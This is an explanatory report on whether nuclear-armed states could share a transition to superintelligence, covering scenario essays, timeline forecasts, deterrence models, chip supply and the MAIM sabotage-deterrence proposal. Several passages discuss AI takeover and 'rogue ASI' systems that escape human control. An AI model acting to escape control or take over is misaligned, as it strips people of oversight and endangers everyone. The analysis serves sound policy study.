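# Sharing the transition to superintelligence between nuclear-armed states: agreements, verification, transparency and trust

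## What a shared transition to superintelligence means

In a shared transition to superintelligence, AI becomes far more capable than people and no single state uses it to gain control over the others. Nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, have nuclear weapons. Some writers on AI and security think these states could share the transition if they first recognised the danger, came to trust one another enough to negotiate, and made agreements they could check. Others think this is impossible or unwise. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence consists of forecasts, scenarios, technical proposals and the record of earlier arms control.

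### Terms

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at roughly human level, though definitions vary considerably. Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so official US statements that use the phrase may be about much less capable systems.

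A state has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is so large that it could disable other states' forces, including their nuclear forces, with little retaliation. In a unipolar outcome, one state or project gains this advantage and uses it to set the course of events. In a multipolar outcome, superintelligence arrives but no state gains a lasting decisive strategic advantage.

Verification, transparency and trust are easy to confuse. Verification is how one party establishes whether another is keeping an agreement, as when inspectors enter a data centre and check that the number of chips matches what its owner reported. Transparency is what a state lets others see of its AI work, whether or not an agreement requires it. For example, a government is being transparent when it publishes the size of its largest training run without a treaty requiring it to. Trust is one state's estimate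 of how likely another is to keep its word when it could gain by breaking it. A government acts on trust when it halts a project because a rival has promised to halt too, before any inspector has checked that the rival did.

An episode of November 2026 shows how verification, transparency and trust differ, although it involved a company and an outside research group with no treaty between them. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They concluded that AI development there was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. The researchers did a verifier's work by inspecting the company from inside,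 but transparency to the public was limited to what Anthropic agreed to release. Anyone who accepts the conclusion without seeing the redacted evidence has to trust both METR and Anthropic, and critics point out that METR needs the company's cooperation to get access. A state with military secrets would have stronger reasons to redact than Anthropic had.

### Three outcomes, and four ways to share

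*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI risk, gives the case for a shared transition in its simplest form. It starts from the claim that advanced AI will soon shift military and political power between states, perhaps far enough to give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. The essay argues that such a period cannot last long, because it is implausible that several groups would hold that advantage at different times and none would use it to entrench itself. It concludes that the period must end in one of three stable conditions: a unipolar order, a multipolar order, or existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or disempowered. A moratorium or a stand-off might hold for a while, but not, according to the essay, for more than a few decades. A global nuclear war might set civilisation back by decades or centuries,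 after which the survivors would probably face much the same possible outcomes.

In the unipolar scenarios, either a nuclear-armed state reaches superintelligence in secret and can then demand what it likes, or its rivals find out and it placates them with token concessions for the few months it still needs. The second scenario works only if the rivals underestimate what is coming. There is a precedent for such a slow reaction. The first foreign inspections of the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme took place two years after a defector disclosed it.

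The post has four multipolar stories:

- A joint project. The nuclear-armed states agree to put all frontier AI development into one data centre complex, under inspections strict enough to satisfy each of them that nobody is building in secret or smuggling the model out. They end with a superintelligence that serves all their governments.
- A secret project that gets caught. The other states answer with serious threats and demand concessions that really do level the field, including a multinational project, which the offender then joins.
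- A winner that gives up its power. One state gets superintelligence first, holds a decisive strategic advantage, and chooses to use it to give all people a roughly equal say in the future.
- A stand-off followed by a treaty. The leading states hold one another back under MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a balance in which each threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. They stay close to level until they can sign a treaty that AI systems of proven reliability enforce.

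From these the paper derives five requirements for a multipolar outcome: verification, broad awareness of the risks of superintelligence, transparency, multinational agreements, and trust between the nuclear weapon states. A successful bid for a unipolar outcome needs nearly the opposite, including secrecy, acceleration, heavy spending on military research and extreme hawkishness. A government that wants to keep both options open will find this difficult, because inspections under a multipolar agreement are meant to remove the secrecy that a unipolar bid needs.

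### The arithmetic

The author also puts numbers on the outcomes. The leading project tries for a unipolar outcome with probability 2/3 and for a multipolar one with probability 1/3. An attempt at the first avoids existential catastrophe one time in four, because a race leaves little room for safety work and the winner may misuse what it has won. An attempt at the second avoids catastrophe three times in four. So:

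- unipolar outcome: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, about 17%
- multipolar outcome: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25%
- existential catastrophe: what remains, 7/12, about 58%

Of those 58 points, 50 come from failed bids for dominance (2/3 × 3/4) and about 8 from failed attempts to share (1/3 × 1/4).

These are one person's guesses, not based on a data set or model, and the ranking of the two survivable outcomes could easily change. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at the author's values.

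| Input changed | Unipolar | Multipolar | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| Leading project bids for dominance with probability 4/5, not 2/3 | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| Bids for dominance avoid catastrophe half the time, not a quarter | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Attempts to share avoid catastrophe half the time, not three quarters | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Leading project bids for dominance with probability 1/2, not 2/3 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

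The unipolar outcome overtakes the multipolar one if the chance of a bid for dominance exceeds 3/4, or if the chance of surviving such a bid exceeds 3/8. Neither threshold is far from the author's figure, and a person could reasonably believe that either chance is that high.

Even if every attempt to share the transition ended safely, catastrophe would remain the most likely outcome, at 50% against 33% for a multipolar outcome, because two in three leading projects would still be racing for dominance. The multipolar outcome becomes the most likely only when the chance of a bid for dominance falls below 2/5. On these numbers, changing what the leading project attempts matters more than making a cooperative attempt safer. A government deciding what to do needs only a judgement of how each attempt would go, and here a bid for dominance has a 1/4 chance of avoiding catastrophe while an attempt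 to share the transition has a 3/4 chance. The case for cooperation rests on that gap, so anyone who rejects the advice to cooperate has to dispute it. It does not depend on the overall estimates of 17% for successful dominance and 25% for a multipolar outcome, which also include a forecast of what leaders will try.

The multiplication also omits cases that start as one kind of outcome and end as the other. A secret project that gets caught and joins a multinational one starts as a bid for dominance and ends as a multipolar outcome. An agreement that one party breaks undetected starts as multipolar and ends with that party dominant. The author's own second story is one of these cases.

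### Are the five requirements necessary?

A shared transition is not strictly necessary, as the author concedes by making an exception for a winner that gives up its power. That would require no inspectors, treaty or trust, but the leaders of one state would have to hold more power than anyone has ever had and then hand it back. Other states cannot plan on that, and they could not verify a promise of it beforehand.

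The five are not equally important in the remaining stories. Awareness of the risk is needed throughout, because states that do not fear a rival's superintelligence will not demand real concessions, as in the token-concession story. The joint project consists mainly of verification and agreements, which come late in the other two stories. The need for trust and transparency seems to vary more. The state that gets caught gives way because it is threatened, not because it trusts its rivals, and they may have discovered its project through spies. In MAIM, each side expects the worst of the other. In both these stories, states must at first be able to see into a rival's work without its consent. This is not transparency, and it is not verification until there is an agreement to check. Trust becomes important when the parties have to commit to something they cannot fully inspect, and how much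 they need depends on how good the inspection is.

The four stories leave out a multipolar outcome in which several states reach superintelligence at about the same time without arranging it. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) treats this as a real possibility. The report came out of a workshop of about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives, which the Canadian think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office held in Ottawa in March 2025. In one of its scenarios, "hypercompetition", there are two or more superintelligences, each under its owner's control, and the danger is a war that AI starts or speeds up.

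Whether such a balance could last depends on whether small leads grow. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a separate analysis of the race without international coordination, assumes that they do. On this assumption, once AI has automated most of the bottlenecks in AI research, the best AI also improves AI fastest, so the leader's advantage widens until it is decisive. If that is right, parity without an agreement would be temporary, and the five requirements would be close to necessary. If progress slows at high levels of capability, or if rivals can copy or steal the leader's AI, parity might hold without a treaty. Nobody has tested either assumption at those levels.

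### Would they be enough?

The five requirements concern relations between states and do not supply a method for keeping a superintelligence under human control. A joint project that built an uncontrollable system would fail as completely as a secret one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat control as a separate unknown from how fast capabilities grow and how many developers are at the frontier. Their "rogue ASI" scenario covers one or more uncontrollable systems, and the danger is the same however many states are involved. The LessWrong author's figures allow for the same failure, since a quarter of the attempts to share still end in catastrophe.

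A balance between governments also doesn't guarantee much to the people they govern. The joint project in the post yields a superintelligence that pleases the administrations of the nuclear-armed states, but not necessarily their citizens. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask for checks within companies and within states, as well as between states, so that no chief executive or political faction can take control of the system that states agreed by treaty to share.

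A commenter on the post objected that its argument rests on a large, undefended assumption that AI will give some state a widely recognised decisive advantage before it endangers everyone, including the state that built it. If humans lose control of AI first, no human faction ever holds the advantage that the other states want to prevent. The author replied that the post makes no such assumption, and that the most likely single course, at about 58%, is that AI takes over while the states are trying to beat one another or failing to coordinate. The author considered a human-held advantage achievable if the leading project has a large secret lead and has also solved the problem of aligning superintelligence, but called that combination unlikely. The author also sympathised with the complaint that the post's opening gives AI takeover too little emphasis.

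The objection affects what an agreement needs to do. If a state can win, the main task is to stop any state from winning alone, and dividing the benefits may be enough to do that. If nobody can win, a treaty that divides the benefits but lets everyone keep building doesn't address the danger, and the parties have to restrain development until they know how to control the result. The rivalry may be dangerous in either case, because leaders who believe that another state is three months from disabling their nuclear forces may act on that belief. The author expects that an intelligence report to that effect would raise tensions above their Cold War peak.

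### How much time there may be

Every step towards an agreement takes time, and forecasters disagree widely about how much is left. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will likely arrive in 2027. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) are much later. The median expert put AGI at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median for superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction, was 2047. Those dates are conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute's definition is also demanding, because the system must outperform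 a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The LessWrong author's estimate falls between these forecasts, at about 50% for superintelligence by the end of 2031.

Neither end of the range should be accepted as it stands. The institute ran its survey in April and May, months before METR's report on Anthropic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts substantially within one year. In January it placed superintelligence around 2034, according to HotNews.ro, in *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). By April, two of its forecasters had median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the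 full automation of coding alone, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its November revision relies heavily on the METR report, whose key evidence outsiders cannot see. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), accepted the direction of the change but put the probability of the automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The November forecasts also assume that nobody slows down on purpose. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

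## Deciding which states must take part

The delay in *AI 2040* depends on the American and Chinese governments. Seven other states have nuclear weapons, and most of them have little advanced AI of their own. The argument for including them anyway is that a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent can use force before that happens.

### Why a declining power may strike early

Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger cannot commit to restraint in the future. Even if it sincerely promises to keep its demands modest, nobody can enforce that promise later. Its rival may then prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance of winning.

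In his model, states A and B divide something in every period, and the whole of it is worth 1 per period. A would win a war now with probability p₁, and from the next period on with a higher probability p₂. A payoff one period away is worth δ times the same payoff today, and a war costs B an amount c. Even if A gives B everything in the first period, A will afterwards demand as much as its new strength allows. B does better by attacking at once when

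δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose a period is a year, δ is 0.9, and one year's control of everything in dispute is worth 1 to B. Permanent control is then worth 10. B has an even chance of winning a war today, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 1, so war now is worth 4. If B's chance of winning is about to fall to 20%, the best peace on offer is worth 1.9, so B attacks. If it will fall only to 45%, the best peace is worth 4.15, so B accepts it.

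In this scenario, B correctly judges A's strength and motives. It attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and it may not expect A ever to invade. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made them much more willing to risk one. He also suggests that the rising state can remedy the problem by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it to the other side. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, as AI chips and model weights do.

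*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, which would be an extreme case. It puts the chance that a state which builds superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. With that advantage, the state could break a treaty and other states could no longer punish it. They might accept a promised share of the wealth rather than risk a nuclear war, if they had any way to make the promise binding.

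Nuclear weapons make war more destructive. In the example with the fall to 20%, once war would do B damage of 2 or more, A can demand everything from the second year on. B must then choose between war and one good year followed by nothing, and it still prefers peace if the damage from war would exceed 4. A nuclear exchange would do far more damage than that. A declining nuclear-armed state therefore has more reason to look for less destructive kinds of force, such as sabotage, a limited strike on data centres, or a threat that carries some risk of escalation. A state without nuclear weapons may have the same motive, but its rival has less to fear from fighting it.

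### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

All this assumes AI could threaten the nuclear deterrent. Deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined AI's effect on deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They later explained their reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

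Missile submarines are usually the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. An attacker could use AI to combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar that may pick up a faint wake on the surface. Underwater drones might then follow each submarine. But seawater blocks nearly all electromagnetic signals, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. The attacker would have to find them all at once, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

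Defenders can also use decoys that broadcast recordings of submarines, or keep their boats in protected waters near home. The US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, when those submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow straits, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

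Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI looks better suited to finding these, because the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and photographs of the launchers are public. An attacker would bombard the area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed per launcher. But the defender has cheap countermeasures that do not require AI as good as the attacker's. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, or move the real ones at night and under cloud.

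*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) disputes the reassuring view of both. It describes a dense constellation of radar satellites, joined by satellites that use laser pulses to detect submarines down to about 200 metres. The lasters need clear weather, and Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could track a submarine continuously. His argument is mainly about cost. He says such a system is physically possible and AI could make it affordable.

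### Missile defence

A state with a good enough missile defence would not need to destroy every enemy weapon. The defence would have less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, separate warheads from decoys, and hit them. AI could help track missiles and identify decoys. But decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and an attacker can use missiles that change direction, fire many at once or target the defences themselves. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system able to stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

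Pimpale expects AI to reverse these economics by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, defense costs more than attack. If AI does most of the design and engineering, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and a country could put tens of thousands of them in orbit. His own figures make so large a fall look difficult. At the two American launch companies he examined, research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending, and production makes up the rest. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of about two or three. For a tenfold cut, production costs would also have to fall by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale thinks cheaper engineering would lower component prices too, but he gives no estimate for the whole system.

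Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Fearon points out that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities or send them into its ports by underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead over long distances.

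### Attacks on command and control

An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy sees the most uncertainty here, because AI is already improving at cyber operations and outsiders know little about the networks involved. A successful intrusion could blind early-warning systems or delay orders. But it would probably only gain the attacker time, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side recovered.

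Lalwani counts over 150 components in the American nuclear command system, many of them backups. Some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Fearon recommends disconnecting the most important systems from outside networks and using printed code tables. An intruder who stays inside a network risks discovery, and one who tests an attack on the real system may appear to be starting a war. A state might still retaliate if an attacker cut its communications. British submarine commanders carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed. Russia reportedly keeps Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership.

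### Losing the deterrent, and fearing its loss

Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike against well-prepared forces, because thousands of steps would have to work together the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expects AI to speed up the contest between those who hide weapons and those who look for them, but not to end it. He points out that AI can also improve deception, for example through fake satellite images or drones that imitate a submarine.

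The main disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast jump in AI capability could create a dangerous period before other states adapt. Some gains, such as a new satellite network, would be easy to see, but better analysis of data that a state already collects might not be visible. Specialists also disagree about how much of an arsenal a strike would have to destroy. Many academics think that destroying 90% achieves little if the rest can still devastate the attacker, but US policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty as very important.

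These reassurances apply best to large and varied arsenals. The UK relies on submarines alone, and North Korea has few weapons of any kind. If AI undermines deterrence, it will probably do so first for states with small arsenals, which are also the least likely to be invited to talks early.

States can fear a loss well before it happens. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. China's reaction to Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, is a current example. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) reports on unofficial talks in July 2025, at which many Chinese participants worried about the shield. They also said China's arsenal was too small for minimum deterrence, given regional security concerns. American participants thought the shield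 was unlikely to work before the end of President Trump's term. China has about 600 warheads and is estimated to have 1,000 by 2030. Golden Dome is only one of several possible reasons for the increase.

A frightened state can make an accident more likely by trying to protect its deterrent, for example by letting junior officers launch, driving its missile trucks faster, or planning to fire on the first warning of attack. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads are already on high alert. Rehman adds that no obvious event would mark the arrival of superintelligence. Even after American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, some officials in Washington refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. He thinks the uncertainty could also help, since a leader who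 doubts that a first strike would work has less reason to try one.

An agreement has to deal with the nuclear-armed states whether or not deterrence survives. If it does, they can still resist an arrangement that others impose on them, and if it is about to fail, they have a reason to act first.

### What each state could block or spoil

The warhead figures below are January 2025 estimates of military stockpiles, excluding retired warheads, by the Stockholm institute SIPRI, reproduced in PIR Center's *Additional Infographics for Chapter 2*. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the world total for January 2026 at about 9,745, some 130 more than a year earlier. The compute column gives rough rankings, because governments do not publish their military computing power and companies own chips in many countries. The last two columns are judgements.

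| State | Warheads | AI compute | Frontier AI | What it could block or spoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | Largest by far | Leads | Any limit on the most advanced AI; access to American chips and design software |
| Russia | 4,309 | Small | Well behind | Any settlement it sees as a threat to its deterrent; UN Security Council action, by veto |
| China | 600 | Second | Second | Any limit on the most advanced AI; supplies of rare earths; Security Council action |
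| France | 290 | Small | Has Mistral, behind the leaders | Security Council action; joint European measures |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Small | Research base of US-owned Google DeepMind | Security Council action; access to its testing expertise |
| India | 180 | Small, growing | Behind the leaders | Controls on where companies build data centres |
| Pakistan | 170 | Very small | None | Regional stability, if India gains an AI-based advantage |
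| Israel | 90 | Small | Strong in chip design and cyber | Limits on sabotage, through its own cyber operations |
| North Korea | 50 | Very small | None | Security of model weights, through hacking; stability in Korea |

The United States and China together have most of the advanced AI but less than half of the world's nuclear warheads. Russia has about 45% of the warheads but no leading AI developer, so a group of states chosen for their ability to build superintelligence would leave out the largest nuclear stockpile.

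### The states that control the chip supply

The governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could do more to slow AI than most nuclear-armed states, because AI chips depend on companies based there. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most leading AI chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory these chips need. Japanese companies supply essential chemicals, silicon wafers and production equipment.

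In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage proposes making access to new chips and design tools conditional on meeting safety standards, with inspections to check compliance. The supplier states would have to cooperate, and their sales records would help establish who owns which chips. But cutting off new supplies does not affect chips already in place, and it becomes less effective as China builds its own chip industry.

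China would also have reason to see the suppliers as an American bloc, because Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are US allies and Taiwan depends on US support. A penalty based on their exports would hurt China far more than the United States. China claims Taiwan and would not accept it as a state party to a treaty, but Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory and might take part on a similar basis. South Korea also matters because its military plans include conventional strikes on North Korean weapons. Rehman warns that better AI tracking could make those plans more threatening to the North.

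### Choosing who negotiates first

A smaller group can usually agree faster, but it leaves out more states that could wreck the result. The warhead counts here come from the same January 2025 estimates.

| Starting group | Warheads outside it | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 5,314 (55%) | Russia has no say and may expect to face two superior powers |
| Those two and Russia | 1,005 (10%) | British and French forces; India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea |
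| The five nuclear-weapon states | 490 (5%) | The four nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| All nine | None | Chip suppliers, and other countries with large data centres |
| The nine, chip suppliers and others | None | Speed and secrecy; more governments can delay or leak |

Talks between the United States and China would at first cover most of the AI that matters. The two countries have cooperated on nuclear questions in the talks on Iran's and North Korea's programmes. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a non-binding agreement that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But participants in the talks that Peach describes treated even a US–Chinese nuclear arms agreement as a long-term goal. A two-party deal would also leave the commitment problem unsolved for Russia. The United States and China might promise it a share of the benefits, but Russia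 would have no assurance beyond that promise.

With Russia included, the group would hold 90% of the world's nuclear warheads. Each of the three states could still fear that the other two would combine against it. Russia might also demand concessions unrelated to AI, although it accepted detailed limits under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also hold the permanent seats on the Security Council. Their record on AI is discouraging. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that the nuclear-weapon states have held no sustained talks on how each would keep humans in control of launch decisions, a much smaller subject than superintelligence.

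Including all nine would give every state with a nuclear deterrent a place in the talks. But India and Pakistan would bring their own conflict, and Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Giving North Korea a formal seat would come close to accepting it as a nuclear power, and could encourage other governments to seek nuclear weapons to gain a place in the talks. Some American participants in the 2025 dialogue already feared that the strikes on Iran that June would push Iran towards building a nuclear weapon.

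A wider group makes more sense if the main danger comes from people outside governments. Fearon worries more about AI helping individuals and small groups to make biological weapons than about a disarming first strike, and a few nuclear-armed states could not control that danger alone. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND volume, suggest a cartel of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. Its members would enforce standards that make it possible to tell military AI from civilian AI. Joining would give companies access to valuable markets, but countries outside the cartel could see it as a way to keep them behind.

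It would probably be most workable for the United States and China to start with limits on the largest AI projects and bring in Russia before they agree on anything that could shift the nuclear balance. They would need parallel arrangements with the chip suppliers from the start. The other nuclear-armed states could join later, but they would need early assurances about their own deterrents that they can check. A general promise of future benefits would leave them in the position of state B. If an excluded state puts more weapons on alert, gives local commanders authority to launch or begins buying AI chips through intermediaries, the group has probably waited too long to include it.

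## Keeping the peace before there is a treaty

Even a first agreement between the United States and China would probably take years to negotiate, and companies will keep building more capable AI meanwhile. Writers on security have proposed three ways to get through that period without a war. The first is for each state to threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to reach superintelligence alone. The second is for states to promise not to attack one another's AI projects and to make themselves harder to hurt. The third is to keep racing, in the belief that speed or leadership gives the best protection.

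### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that states that are behind have a reason to stop the leader's project before it is finished. If the leader builds a superintelligence and controls it, the leader can dominate everyone else, and if the leader loses control, the AI threatens everyone. The leader can't calm the other states with promises, because of the commitment problem.

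Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended the proposal against its critics. They think the likeliest route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. They say most projections give such a process months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. A worried state could then use increasingly severe measures:

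1. Espionage: its intelligence services watch the rival's laboratories, chips, data centres and scientists.
2. Covert sabotage: its agents spoil training runs or damage equipment, and it denies responsibility.
3. Overt cyberattacks on AI data centres.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

The state would climb this ladder one step at a time, so that its rival could back down. For this to work, the state must be able to see how far the rival has automated its research, and must convince the rival that it would attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Under MAIM, states would also leave their own AI projects exposed to attack. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them heavily. They would discuss which activities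 they regard as intolerable, and later replace some spying with inspections.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, states threaten to attack first, whereas under mutual assured destruction, where both sides have a second-strike capability, they threaten to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore reject the objection that a victim might not know who sabotaged its project, since the prospect of sabotage can discourage a developer even if the saboteur stays anonymous. Their argument also only needs MAIM to last for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

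The difference also appears in a formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A state considering a nuclear first strike has probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. Success is worth V, failure brings retaliation that costs D, and the attempt costs I in either case. The strike pays only if V is greater than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. A state with a 90% chance of success needs a prize worth more than about 12 to justify the attack. With a 50% chance it needs more than 102, and with a 10% chance more than 910. A secure second-strike capability keeps the peace because it lowers the attacker's chance of success and so raises the prize needed to justify an attack.

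According to the paper, the AI race has no equivalent of D. If the leader succeeds, the follower is too weak to retaliate. If the leader loses control of its AI, the follower suffers too, so holding back gains the follower nothing. MAIM tries to restore a penalty by imposing it before the project is complete. But the paper assumes the leader would dominate in every field. The follower would keep some power to retaliate if submarines and decoys still protected its nuclear weapons.

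### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

MAIM only works if governments can tell how close their rivals are to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Chips and data centres are fairly visible, but new algorithms are not. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors. Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack, or it might miss a new model design and fail to respond. Spying can itself raise tensions, because a state that can watch a rival's project can often steal from it.

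Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race more dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they recommend would improve visibility. They are right about the race, but a policy of attacking on warning makes each misjudgement more harmful. Even METR's researchers, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could estimate the company's pace only very roughly, and a foreign intelligence service would rarely get such access.

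States also need to know what would provoke an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: a state must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The threatening state must also have both the capability and the will to act, the threatened harm must outweigh the gain from crossing the line, and the other side must respond to incentives.

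Abecassis considers the red line MAIM's main weakness. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model trained for programming may also be good at AI research, and its developers can't reliably predict how good. Once research is fully automated, there may be little time left to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can deter without an exact line. The United States has not specified exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to shut down the American power grid. They add that minor sabotage can warn a rival that it has gone too far. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas no single event marks the point at which AI has taken over most research.

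The plan is also circular, because inspections would help states see the red line, but states would have to obtain those inspections by threatening to attack over a line they cannot yet see. Abecassis suggests drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily, but the earlier line would also delay useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could later support limits of this kind.

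Sabotage may achieve too little. According to MIRI, a developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and an attack on chips at many sites would probably miss most of them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those within its reach. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he had not seen it stop AI development in any exercise. A state could also move its data centres underground or spread training across many places. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that fortifying them would take time and money. They think MAIM is useful even against a determined state, because it would slow its bid for superintelligence and make the bid more obvious.

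This is a reasonable answer for a temporary arrangement, since a delay is valuable if governments use it to negotiate. But AI could also improve defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which generally favours deterrence, warns that better surveillance and security might make covert sabotage infeasible. States could then threaten only missile strikes, a situation it considers dangerously unstable.

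An advance in algorithms is harder to deal with because, unlike a data centre, a new training method has no fixed location and researchers can carry it in their heads. If the method needs far fewer chips, hundreds of ordinary data centres might be suitable, and a rival could not sensibly attack them all. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument relies on frontier AI needing billions of dollars' worth of hardware, as it does today. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted verification could help if AI development becomes less centralised, but, as AI Frontiers points out, those tools do not yet exist. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, thinks a sudden jump would be surprising, because progress has been fairly steady so far. MAIM would still be of little help if one happened.

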